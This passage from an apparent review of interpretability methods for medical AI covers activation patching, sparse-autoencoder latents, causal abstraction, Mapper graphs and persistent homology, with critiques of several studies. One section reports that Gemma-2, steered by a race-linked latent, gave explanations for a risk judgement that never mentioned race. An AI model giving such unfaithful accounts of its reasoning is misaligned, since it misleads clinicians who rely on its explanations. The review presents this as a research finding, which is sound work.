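Ahsan and colleagues also gave OLMo summaries of real hospital stays, which are closer to clinical decisions than invented patients are. They selected 1,000 summaries of women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "Mrs." with "patient". They then used patches to assign a gender or a race and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, at the last token of the prompt. They used layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, and doubled the activation in both cases.

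Across four wordings of the question, OLMo predicted a risk of depression an average of 3.50 ± 2.2 percentage points more often for patients assigned as female than for those assigned as male. The gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 ± 5.8 points. When the team wrote the attribute into the prompt instead, the gaps were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race.

For gender, the patch had almost exactly the same effect as the word. For race, the patch's effect was about twice as large as the word's. This might suggest a bias that the written word does not reveal, but the results varied so much between wordings that the difference may not be meaningful. The race patch was also less reliable. When asked for the patient's race, the model gave the intended answer in about 78% of cases, compared with about 95% for gender.

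Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, and some research has found higher rates in Black adults. The gaps may therefore reflect patterns in the training text that have some basis in medical statistics. But every patient's summary stayed the same, so the model's predictions depended on the patient's group as well as their own history.

The diagnosis test was much smaller, with one teaching case for gender and one for race. Ahsan and colleagues sampled 500 ranked lists of possible diagnoses and compared the average rank of the correct diagnosis. It differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients (*p* = 0.004) and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients (*p* = 0.02). Since the lists are repeated answers to the same case, these *p*-values show that the model's answers to that case differ, but not that its answers to other cases would. Ahsan and colleagues also note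 that they studied a single model, varied the prompts little, and used simplistic demographic categories.

Researchers who can't access a model's activations can still change its input. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 this way. They wrote versions of 2,000 medical questions that differed only in the patient's pronouns (he, she or they), and also removed the decisive symptoms one at a time, which gave about 69,000 items. They used a text-comparison model to score how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning was between the pronoun versions, where 1 means the same meaning.

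The average similarity was about 0.85, and the lowest 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73 to 0.75. Ghosh and colleagues read a sample of pairs near that cut-off. Some emphasised a different symptom or ordered the steps differently, others added or dropped a step in the patient's care, and some differed only in tone. Different reasoning could still lead to the same final diagnosis.

It is hard to tell how much of this the pronouns caused, because a language model can reason differently each time it answers, and the comparisons are all between different pronouns, never between two runs of the same question. Some differences may also be correct. The symptoms in the divergent cases include hirsutism (male-pattern hair growth in women) and gestational age (the length of a pregnancy), and a doctor's reasoning about these should also change if the patient becomes "he".

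### What a patch establishes

Ahsan and colleagues' experiment shows that the activation at the end of the disease name can change the patient's gender, but not that OLMo normally determines the gender there. The doubled "Male" activation is a strong signal that could override the rest of the network even if the model usually gets the gender from somewhere else.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, gives a small example of this problem. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off *B*, the network behaves as before, so *A* seems to be the mechanism. A colleague who switches off *A* instead concludes that *B* is the mechanism. Both explanations are incomplete, even though the measurements are correct. To discover that both units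 matter, the researchers have to set one of them to 1 while the input is 0 and see the output change.

The paper calls this overdetermination, meaning that several routes through the network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. In a large network, some of these routes may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which experiment would reveal them. The size of a patch's effect is therefore well defined and measurable, but it does not establish that the patched component is *the* place where something happens.

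Removing something from a model's activations, instead of inserting it, can give evidence about what the model normally uses. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks an activation into many features, called latents. In two versions of Google's Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion weights, they looked for the latent that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive latent became active at the words "African American" and at stigmatising words, such as "cocaine" and "incarceration" in the smaller model.

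When Ahsan and Wallace switched this latent off, the share of Black patients in the smaller model's vignettes about cocaine abuse fell from 88% to 46%. Instructing the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share only to 64%. In the larger model's vignettes about uterine fibroids, switching the latent off reduced the share from 99% to 73%, while the instruction reduced it to 84%. These results are better evidence that the models normally use the latent, because the exaggeration shrank without it. In more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence for a diagnosis in a patient's notes, switching the latent off did not reliably reduce bias.

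They also strengthened the latent associated with Black patients while the model judged whether a hospital patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Strengthening latents associated with white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The method for choosing the strength favoured settings that produced more "yes" answers, so the size of the rise is weak evidence of what would happen in everyday use, and the difference between the Black and white latents is more informative.

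The prompt asked the model to state the patient's race and explain its answer. None of the explanations contained a race-related term. In one example, the model cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication, although only the strengthened latent had changed since its earlier "no". A doctor reading that explanation would have no reason to suspect that race had influenced the answer.

### Maps of medical knowledge

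Several groups have used patching to locate medical knowledge in a network, partly to guide later corrections. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two compounds belongs to a given drug class. Changing "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor" in the question switches the correct answer from one compound to the other. The team then copied activations from the run on the original question into the run on the changed one and measured how much of the original preference returned, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

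The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a related model with extra training on biomedical text. In both models, patching the name of the drug class worked best in roughly the first ten layers, and at the middle tokens of the name rather than the last. Patching a single MLP had very little effect, but patching about ten neighbouring MLPs at once restored up to 0.76 of the preference on average.

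*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) studied five models, including GPT-OSS-120B and the medical model MedGemma-27B. It combined patching with three other methods: removing whole layers, measuring how strongly the weights affected the model's error, and checking how activations cluster. In Llama-3.3-70B, most medical knowledge appeared to lie in the first half of the network, with symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40 and drugs in layers 15–45. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, which can distort distances, the representation of a patient's age also jumped between 17 and 18, perhaps because text about people changes at legal adulthood.

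*Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical facts in smaller Llama models and found that edits worked best in layers 4–8. Earlier work on general facts had pointed to the middle layers.

These studies agree on little beyond the importance of the early part of the network. The ranges that Marinescu and colleagues give for symptoms cover almost half of the model's layers. The best place to edit a fact is also not necessarily where the model stores it. Peter Hase and colleagues, who introduced the rewrite score, reported surprising differences between the two locations in general language models. For now, the maps can suggest where to begin a correction, but researchers still have to check whether it worked.

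### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more ambitious aim is to find the procedure that a network follows. Causal abstraction formally defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) bases its version on work by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

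Suppose we propose that OLMo writes a vignette in two steps, first looking up and storing the typical gender for the disease, then writing a description to match. To test this, we run the two-step algorithm on sarcoidosis but replace the stored gender with the one from prostate cancer, so the algorithm describes a man with sarcoidosis. We then make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it also describes a man. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

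The stored gender may not sit in any single activation, so researchers pass a layer's activations through a reversible map, swap part of the result, and convert it back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

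The proof works because the map is unrestricted. If a layer still contains everything about the input, the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from that layer and then write in whichever activations will produce the desired output. The match would then be evidence about the map, not about how the network works.

Experiments confirmed the problem on a language task, in which the model had to finish sentences about one person giving something to another. The proposed algorithm used the order of the names. Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm in 100% of test swaps when the map was complex enough. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore removes the trivial matches, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and Sutter and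 colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks do not always do so.

The theorem would undermine a claim that a clinical model follows a diagnostic guideline if the only evidence were a match through a very flexible map. It does not affect Ahsan and colleagues' patches, because they copy and enlarge an activation without a learned map.

### The dead salmon test

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look active by chance.

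According to the paper, methods for explaining AI models have the same weakness. It cites the heat maps that barely change when a network's weights are random, and sparse autoencoders that have found seemingly meaningful features in untrained language models. A latent that responds to "African American", as in Ahsan and Wallace's study, would therefore be weak evidence by itself. Their finding has better support because removing or strengthening the latent changed the model's outputs.

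As a remedy, the paper proposes running the same method on randomised copies of the network. Let *T* be the score of the explanation for the real network, such as its accuracy, and let *T*₁ to *T_B* be the scores for *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with }T_b\ge T}{B+1}.$$

A small value means that the randomised networks rarely give such a good explanation. One experiment trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probe did better than guessing at every layer, but its results were not significantly better at any layer than those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information that a probe detects can be present in the words themselves and survive a pass through random layers.

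Khwaja and colleagues trained probes to distinguish two opposite classes of drugs, alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists, from the activations at the class name. Summing the activations over the whole name gave near-perfect results, even before the first layer. They take this as evidence that the models hold pharmacological meaning across several tokens. But the two names contain different tokens, so a probe could probably tell them apart even in an untrained network. The study's patching results do not depend on this probe.

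*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the comparison with random networks as a low bar, since passing it does not rule out other explanations that fit equally well. It also recommends that researchers report the uncertainty of their results and every explanation that fits.

A fully random network would be of little use as a control for Ahsan and colleagues' vignettes, because it could not write a vignette. The paper lists less drastic controls, such as rotating activations at random. Here, that would mean inserting vectors with the same length as the doubled "Male" activation but random directions, and counting how often the patient's gender changes. If none of 20 such vectors had as large an effect as the real one, the *p*-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

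## Topology: a Mapper graph of a cancer-report classifier

A topological analysis uses a model's activations on thousands of cases to describe which cases form separate groups and where one group blends into the next. Activation patching, by contrast, changes a few activations in a single run of the model.

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. Science News' *Turning numbers into shapes offers potential medical benefits* gives the standard example of a coffee cup, which one can squash into a doughnut because its handle already forms a ring. Topology keeps track of a shape's separate pieces and loops but ignores distances and angles. This can help with noisy data, because small measurement errors change the distances between patients' data points but usually leave the groups and loops intact.

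### Twelve points on a circle

Mapper, which Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007, turns a cloud of points into a network diagram. It works on points with hundreds of coordinates, but the twelve hour marks on a clock face of radius 1 are enough to show the steps.

1. Choose a filter, which is a function that gives each point a number. Here it is the height above the centre of the clock: 1 for the 12, 0.87 for the 11 and the 1, 0.5 for the 10 and the 2, and 0 for the 9 and the 3. The lower half has the same values with a minus sign.
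2. Cover the range of the filter with overlapping intervals, such as −1 to −0.4, −0.6 to 0.6, and 0.4 to 1.
3. Cluster the points within each interval. Suppose the rule links any two points less than 0.6 apart (neighbouring hours are 0.52 apart). The top interval then contains one cluster, from 10 to 2, and the bottom interval contains one, from 4 to 8. The middle interval contains two: 2, 3 and 4 on the right, and 8, 9 and 10 on the left.
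4. Draw a node for each cluster and connect two nodes if their clusters share a point. The top node shares the 2 with the right node and the 10 with the left one. The bottom node shares the 4 and the 8 with them.

The result is four nodes joined in a ring. The graph keeps the circle's loop but loses its radius and the positions of the twelve points.

Each step involves a choice that can change the graph. If the filter were distance from the centre, all twelve points would have the value 1 and form a single node, so the loop would disappear. If the clustering rule linked points up to 1.8 apart, the two sides of the middle interval would merge, because the 2 and the 10 are 1.73 apart. The graph would then be a chain of three nodes. Anyone can see that a loop is missing when the points lie on a clock face, but nobody can see this when the points have 900 coordinates.

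### From breast tumours to activations

In an early medical use of topology, Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson (2011) analysed gene activity in breast tumours from about 300 Dutch patients. Their paper, *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers*, describes a group of patients who had all survived and whose cancer had not spread to other organs. The group had a distinct pattern of gene activity and did not fit the accepted classes of breast cancer, and ordinary clustering did not find it. They named it c-MYB+, after a gene.

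The analysis identified the group using only the distinction between tumours and healthy tissue, without information about the patients' outcomes, so the perfect survival is not an artefact of how the group was selected. But a graph of 300 tumours contains many possible groups, and one of them may look remarkable by chance, so the finding needs confirmation in other patients.

The points in that graph are tumours, and no AI model is involved. To study a neural network, researchers can use its activations as the points. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) did this in *TopoAct* for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran 300,000 photographs through it and recorded one activation vector per photograph at each of nine layers. They used the vector's length as the filter and divided its range into 70 intervals that overlapped by 20%, 30% or 50%.

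The graphs contained branches and loops that the team could often interpret. In one layer, the top three classes in a node with 381 activation vectors were rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs, a seemingly random mixture. Two branches led away from the node, one with activations that responded to animals' legs and the other to human faces. The rugby and elephant photographs contained both. t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions, scattered the same activations over the whole picture.

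In a smaller network, deer and horses separated into two branches only in the last layer. If a network confuses two classes, someone could use such a graph to look for the layer where they should separate. The same would apply to two diagnoses.

Rathore and colleagues did not change any activations, so the branches show how the network represents photographs but not whether later layers use the distinction. They also warn of confirmation bias, since users may "tune the parameters until they see what they want to see". In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2023) also found that Mapper graphs can show how image networks organise their classes from layer to layer.

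### A network that reads pathology reports

*Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning* (Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues, 2023) applies Mapper to a model that extracts facts for a cancer registry from pathology reports, which describe how a tumour looks under the microscope. The most important fact is the primary site, the organ where the cancer began, for which there are 66 categories. The model also extracts the tumour's type, grade and behaviour, and the side of the body it is on.

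The reports came from the Louisiana Tumor Registry, with 236,519 for training and 78,856 for testing. The network represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers and scans each report for patterns three, four and five words long. It combines the strongest responses into an embedding of 900 numbers for the whole report and bases all its answers on this embedding.

To build the graph, Spannaus and colleagues ran reports from the training set through the network several times with dropout. Dropout switches off connections at random, here with probability one half, so the same report produces a slightly different embedding and score each time. They averaged the scores for each report. Their filters included the true primary site, the network's average prediction, and the average score it gave to the true site. They then reduced the embeddings from 900 numbers to 100 and clustered them. Each node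 in the graph is a group of reports with the same true site, similar scores and similar embeddings.

In the picture of the graph, breast cancer forms a large connected piece, with prostate cancer as another piece above it. Spannaus and colleagues used the true site as one of the filters so that every node would contain reports with only one true site. Breast and prostate reports would therefore be in different nodes even if the network constantly confused them, so their separation isn't evidence that the network distinguishes the two cancers well.

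The breaks *within* a site are more informative. "Other digestive organs" and "other digestive and biliary tract" each form several small, disconnected pieces, and the network often assigns these reports to a neighbouring organ. Another manuscript of the paper, *Topological interpretability for deep learning*, suggests that such tumours may have spread from elsewhere. More simply, these may be leftover categories for tumours without a clear site, with no typical vocabulary for a network to learn. The filters also contribute to the breaks by separating high-scoring reports from low-scoring ones.

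### Words for breast and prostate cancer

A node is only a set of reports, so Spannaus and colleagues needed another step to find out what the reports have in common. For each site, they selected the nodes that the network classified with more than 97% accuracy and collected the words in those reports. They ranked the words by a function called the distance to measure, where "measure" refers to a probability distribution, in this case of words. Its discrete form is

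$$\hat d^{\,2}(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert x-X_i(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here *x* is the network's vector for a word, and *X*₁(*x*) to *X_K*(*x*) are its *K* nearest neighbours among all the words in reports with the same true site. The function is the average squared distance to those neighbours. A word in a crowded region gets a low value, which puts it near the top of the list. Averaging over many neighbours makes the result less sensitive to outliers than using only the nearest one.

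For breast cancer, the first ten words were "absent", "htn", "individual", "obvious", "marked", "barrett", "hyperplastic", "kb", "hemorrhagic" and "herpes". For prostate cancer, the list began with "cellular", "firm", "htn", "marked" and "examined". Eleven of the first 25 words for breast cancer are also among the first 25 for prostate cancer, so they can hardly help the network tell the two cancers apart. The other manuscript lists 50 words for each site, but neither "breast" nor "prostate" is among them, and "intraductal", which does fit breast cancer, comes 32nd.

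Spannaus and colleagues conclude that the model has learned rules with clinically relevant information, and they support this by interpreting some of the words medically. They take "htn" as hypertension, which some research links to both cancers, and "kb" as part of NF-κB, a protein involved in both. But a pathologist identifies a breast tumour from tissue, not blood pressure, and "kb" could equally be someone's initials. They also say that "pn" indicates prostate cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. But "pn" is the prefix for the lymph node stage of many cancers, including those that have not reached the nodes, and the preprocessing had removed the digit that shows whether they have. They don't explain "barrett", which usually refers to a condition of the oesophagus but is also a surname, like "kimbrell" and "blanchard" further down the lists.

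The lists make more sense as a description of vocabulary. The distance to measure is low for words that resemble many other words in the reports, and pathologists use many descriptive adjectives. A word that identifies the organ may rank low because it has few close neighbours, even if the network relies on it heavily. The formula doesn't measure how a word affects the score for breast cancer. The network's answers enter the calculation only through the choice of reports, and its training only through the word vectors.

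Spannaus and colleagues acknowledge that context is also missing and plan to include longer phrases. "Absent" means little to a reader who doesn't know what was absent, and the network itself processes several words at a time.

### Intervals, overlap and smoothing

Mapper's user has to choose the length and overlap of the intervals, and these choices can determine whether the graph shows a loop in the data. For example, turning the clock face by half an hour moves the marks to heights of about ±0.26, ±0.71 and ±0.97. The marks still lie on the same circle, but none now falls where the intervals overlap, between 0.4 and 0.6 or between −0.6 and −0.4. With the same settings as before, Mapper produces four unconnected nodes instead of a loop.

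*Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper* (Carrière, Michel and Oudot, 2017) gives a rule that prevents this. The overlap must be larger than the greatest difference in filter value between any two points that count as neighbours. On the turned clock, that difference is 0.52, but the overlap was 0.2. An overlap of 0.55 restores the ring and also works for the clock in its original position.

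Their full procedure sets the parameters in order:

1. Draw a random subset of the data and find the greatest distance from any data point to the subset. Points within this distance, *δ*, count as neighbours.
2. Find *V*, the greatest difference in the filter between two neighbours.
3. Choose an overlap *g* between a third and a half of an interval's length.
4. Make the intervals slightly longer than *V*/*g*.

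Carrière and colleagues compare the result with the Reeb graph, the ideal graph that one would obtain from the complete shape instead of a sample. Under their conditions, the error is at most

$$r+2\,\omega(\delta),$$

where *r* is the length of the intervals and *ω*(*δ*) is a bound on how much the filter can change over the distance *δ*. Short intervals therefore give a more accurate graph, but the overlap rule permits them only if the points lie close together. (Twelve points are too few for the guarantee. For a circle, the conditions require about 50.) The method also gives confidence regions, which help to separate real loops and branches from artefacts.

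The proof assumes a single continuous filter and points sampled from a smooth shape. Spannaus and colleagues followed the guidelines of Carrière and colleagues for the intervals and the overlap, but they used several filters, one of which, the true primary site, is categorical. The guarantee therefore does not cover their graph. For *TopoAct*, Rathore and colleagues considered the same theory but decided they could not verify its assumptions for activations. They instead followed the common practice of trying many settings and keeping those that give stable structures. Carrière and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because such stability has no statistical guarantee.

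Spannaus and colleagues do not report how the graph changes with other intervals or overlaps. They did vary *K*, the number of neighbours that controls the smoothing in the distance-to-measure function. Since the pathology reports are private, they trained a second network on posts from four discussion groups in the public 20 Newsgroups collection to identify which group each post came from.

A low *K* favours words in small, tight groups, so changing *K* can reverse a ranking. Suppose the four nearest neighbours of one word lie at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 3, while those of another all lie at a distance of 1. With *K* = 2, the first word has a value of 0.01 and the second a value of 1, so the first ranks higher. With *K* = 4, the first word's value rises to about 4.5 and the second ranks higher.

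| Share of words used as neighbours | Approximate *K* | First words for the atheism group | First words for the space group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | mostly names and parts of e-mail addresses | moons, jupiters, jovian |
| 10% | 600 | unwilling, hatred, victims | moons, jupiters, jovian |
| 25% | 1,600 | unwilling, practised, adultery | orbiters, landers, jupiters |

The space group's words remain on topic throughout, although "moons" falls from first place to 20th. For the atheism group, the kind of explanation depends on the smoothing. The e-mail addresses belonged to frequent posters and recurred because replies quoted earlier messages. Spannaus and colleagues find the list with these addresses difficult to interpret without going back to the posts, but say that the words at 10% need no further interpretation.

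That is a judgement of plausibility. A network with nearly 99% accuracy on its training posts may well have learned to recognise frequent posters, much as the pneumothorax classifier learned to recognise chest drains. If so, the e-mail addresses would be the faithful explanation, and the higher setting would hide a shortcut. We cannot tell from the lists alone which explanation is right. For the pathology reports, the team published only the words at 25%.

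The same method can explain a single text. In one example, someone asks for advice on graphics software for a friend, and the network assigns the post to the computer graphics group with probability 0.98. "Graphics" is the first word in the explanation, but "help" and "hi" come next, ahead of "pc" and "software".

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

Spannaus and colleagues present stability as an advantage of their method over LIME and SHAP. They measured it with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the explanation to a change in the input:

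$$L(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

In this formula, *g*(*x*) is the explanation for a text *x*, and *x*′ ranges over nearby texts with the same label. They calculated the formula's value for 500 random test texts from each data set and reported the largest. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Data | Mapper method | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology reports | 0.0013 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
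| Newsgroup posts | 0.246 | 0.561 | 0.902 |

On the pathology reports, LIME's constant is more than 400 times as large as the Mapper method's, but the methods' outputs are on different scales. LIME's scores are coefficients in a formula that imitates the network, SHAP's are shares of the network's output, and the Mapper method's are distances between word vectors. Dividing all of LIME's scores by 1,000 would lower its constant to 0.00057, less than half of the Mapper method's, without changing any word's rank. A fair comparison would first put the outputs on a common scale or compare only the order of the words.

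Even on a common scale, a low constant could be a bad sign. A method that returned the same list of words for every report would have a constant of zero but explain none of them. The Mapper method is probably closer to this extreme than LIME, because it scores words against the vocabulary of an entire class, and the test compares only texts from the same class. On the newsgroup posts, its advantage over LIME shrinks to a factor of about 2.3.

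Stability was also the only property the team compared. They did not remove highly ranked words to see whether the network's prediction changed. One could delete "absent", "htn" and "barrett" from breast cancer reports, record the drop in the score, and compare it with the drop after deleting random words that are equally common. DeGrave and colleagues used the same kind of control when they swapped random patches of X-rays. Spannaus and colleagues do propose training a new network on the selected words alone, mainly to save time. If it performed as well as the original, this would show that the words contain enough information for the task, but not that the original network used them.

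### Mapper since 2025

There seem to be few, if any, newer Mapper studies of medical networks. *TopoAlign* (2026) lists cancer research, gene expression and neuroscience among Mapper's uses in data analysis, but its examples from explainable AI involve general image classifiers and language models. They include studies of how activations change from layer to layer, during further training and under deliberate attack. Two of the tools it describes, GALE and MOUNTAINEER, use Mapper graphs to compare explanation methods for the same model. This could also help with medical models, since LIME and SHAP often disagree.

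*MAPLE* (2026) addresses the problem of settings by choosing the intervals from the data. It uses Mapper to make predictions, with a separate model for each region of the graph. It is meant for data in which the same stage of an outcome can arise in different ways.

*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) used a design that would suit the pathology reports. It examined RoBERTa-Large, a language model fine-tuned to recognise offensive posts, on posts with ambiguous labels. The filter was the direction in which the embeddings varied most, and did not use the labels. The study coloured the same graph once by the human labels and once by the model's predictions. The human labels formed a patchwork, while the predictions were nearly uniform within each connected piece. The model had apparently assigned whole regions to one class, even where people disagreed about individual posts.

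Some of this uniformity is expected, because a classifier bases its prediction on the embedding, but the graph could have turned out otherwise. In the graph of pathology reports, breast and prostate cancer had to separate because the graph was built using the true site. Rebuilding that graph without the true site, then colouring it first by true site and then by predicted site, would show where the network merges cancers that pathologists distinguish.

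## Topology: loops and cavities as inputs to medical models

Persistent homology records the scales at which separate pieces, loops and cavities in a data set appear and vanish. It measures how long each feature lasts across all scales, whereas a Mapper graph shows the data at one choice of settings. Researchers usually convert the result into numbers and train a classifier on them. The topological features are then the medical model's input rather than a description of its activations, and supporters often argue that this makes the model easier to explain.

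### The corners of a square

We start with the four corners of a square with side length 1 and let a distance *t* grow from zero. We join any two corners that are at most *t* apart, and fill in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are there.

1. Below *t* = 1, the corners are four separate pieces.
2. At *t* = 1, the four sides appear. They join the corners into one piece and form a loop around the empty middle.
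3. At *t* = √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. The triangles they complete cover the square, so the loop vanishes.

The loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. A persistence diagram plots it as a point with these two numbers as coordinates, and plots every piece and cavity the same way. A cavity needs a third dimension. For example, six points one unit from a centre, in front, behind, left, right, above and below, form a hollow shell at √2, which fills in at 2. Features that vanish soon after they appear lie near the diagram's diagonal, and analysts often treat them as noise.

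In an image, brightness can take the place of distance. One adds pixels in order from darkest to brightest. Dark pixels around a bright spot form a loop, which vanishes once the spot's own pixels are added.

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every patient, but diagrams differ in their number of points. *Topological Signatures vs. Gradient Histograms* (Ahmed, 2025) illustrates one solution with a 5 by 5 pixel image. Two of its loops last from brightness level 3 to 5, and one from 4 to 5. Counting the loops present at each of the five levels gives the list 0, 0, 2, 3, 0, known as a Betti vector. The list has a fixed length, but it no longer shows where in the image the loops are. Other conversions blur the diagram onto a grid of pixels or reduce it to a single number, such as its entropy, which is high when many features have similar lifetimes.

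### What the stability theorem guarantees

Measurements contain errors, so these features would be useless if a slight error could change the diagram completely. David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer ruled this out in a theorem that they published in full in 2007. If *f* and *g* give the brightness of each pixel *x* in two images of the same size, and *D*(*f*) and *D*(*g*) are their diagrams, then

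$$d_B\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le\max_x|f(x)-g(x)|.$$

The left side is the bottleneck distance. Each point in either diagram is paired with a point in the other or with the nearest spot on the diagonal, and the distance is the largest move in the pairing that makes this largest move as small as possible. If no pixel changes by more than 3 grey levels, no point moves by more than 3, and only loops that last 6 levels or less can appear or vanish.

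When points in a cloud move, each point in the diagram moves by at most twice the largest distance that any point in the cloud moved (Souto and Diamantis, 2026, *A Mathematical Framework for Topological Causal Data Analysis*). If the top right corner of the square moves 0.1 to the right, the top side grows from 1 to 1.1 and the loop lasts from 1.1 to 1.41. The loop's point in the diagram therefore moves by 0.1, within the limit of 0.2.

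But a single extra point can destroy the loop. A fifth point in the middle of the square is 0.71 from every corner, so when the sides appear at 1, each side completes a triangle with the middle point and no hole forms. The theorem still holds, because adding a point 0.71 away from all the others counts as a large change. A patient with unusual values, or a typing error in a record, can have the same effect.

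Souto and Diamantis recommend more robust constructions for such data. One is the distance to measure, the averaging function that Spannaus and colleagues used to rank words. If it averages over a share *m* of the data, the diagram can shift by at most 1/√*m* times a distance that depends on how much of the data moved and how far. With *m* = 0.1, moving one patient out of 252 by one unit can shift the diagram by at most 0.2. A larger *m* lowers this limit but blurs small features.

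The stability theorem applies to the persistence diagram, but the features computed from it for the classifier may be less stable. For example, slight noise can create hundreds of short-lived loops, which barely affect the bottleneck distance but greatly increase the loop count. A small change in the classifier's input can also cause a large change in its output. A stable diagram therefore does not guarantee a stable prediction or explanation.

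### Deaths in the first year after a lung transplant

*Early identification of high-risk individuals for mortality after lung transplantation* (Tran-Dinh, Atchade and colleagues, 2026) applied persistent homology to the records of 252 patients who received a lung transplant at one Paris hospital between 2015 and 2020, 63 of whom died within a year. Each record contained 49 clinical features, such as age, diagnosis, days on a ventilator and complications in intensive care.

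The team added 27 topological features, nine each for pieces, loops and cavities. Each set of nine consists of their number, their entropy and seven measures of their overall size. The main text does not make clear which points form the cloud for a single patient. A small neural network used the clinical and topological features to predict death within a year. The team cross-validated it by training on four fifths of the patients and testing on the rest, in rotation.

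| Input | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Clinical and topological features | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) |
| Clinical features only | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| Topological features only | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) |
| Lung Transplant Risk Index, an existing score | 0.71 (0.63–0.79) |
| FEV₁, a breathing test before the operation | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) |

Adding the topological features raised the AUROC by 0.08 (*p* < 0.001). These features come from the same records, so they contain no new measurement of the patient, but they may present existing patterns in a form that a network can learn from only 63 deaths. However, the comparison doesn't show that topology was necessary, because 27 other formulas applied to the same records might have helped as much. The form of the features also matters, since adding the raw diagrams instead of the converted features gave an AUROC of 0.74, lower than with no topology.

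The last row of the table is harder to explain, because FEV₁, the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second, ranked the patients at least as well by itself as the full model did. Its accuracy was lower (78% against 90%), and Tran-Dinh and colleagues point out that FEV₁ cannot reflect anything that happens after the operation. But its ranking score of 0.89 is surprisingly high for a test of lungs that the surgeons then removed, and Tran-Dinh and colleagues still describe their own model as the best on both measures.

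Other figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the model's accuracy as 87.4%, 89% and 90% in different places. At the reported sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 90%, the model would misclassify about 29 of the 252 patients, but the analysis of its errors covers only 12. No other hospital has tested the model, and the team calls for a study at several centres.

The team used SHAP to explain the network. The five features with the highest scores were acute kidney failure, time on a ventilator, a severity score on arrival in intensive care, length of stay there, and antibody-mediated rejection of the lung within a year of the transplant. All five are clinical features that a doctor would recognise as danger signs without a model, and several describe complications that may come shortly before death.

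One of the SHAP plots shows ten features separately and groups "the remaining 39", for a total of 49, which is the number of clinical features. The SHAP analysis therefore seems to leave out the topological features. If so, it explains either a network without them or only part of the full network's output, and either way it doesn't show where the extra 0.08 comes from.

The team also found more loops in the survivors' diagrams and more cavities in those of patients who died. The paper refers to "topological lung differences", but the data are entries in a table, not images of lung tissue, and it doesn't name any condition or course of illness that a cavity would represent.

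Suppose four patients form the corners of a square. Two are young, one with low blood pressure and one with high, and two are old, with the same difference. The loop means that there is nobody in the middle, which a doctor can describe and perhaps explain. With 49 variables, a loop is hard to interpret because the gap is a region of a space that nobody can picture, and its boundary may involve all the variables.

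Even the simple loop depends on the units. If age is in months instead of years, the square becomes a rectangle with sides of 1 and 12, and the loop lasts only from 12 to 12.04. Putting all variables on a common scale removes the dependence on units, but someone still has to decide how much a year of age should count relative to a day on a ventilator. Tran-Dinh and colleagues flagged about a third of their data as possibly containing outliers and kept them as vital information. Outliers can determine whether a loop exists, as the fifth point in the square showed.

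### Loops against edges in retinal photographs

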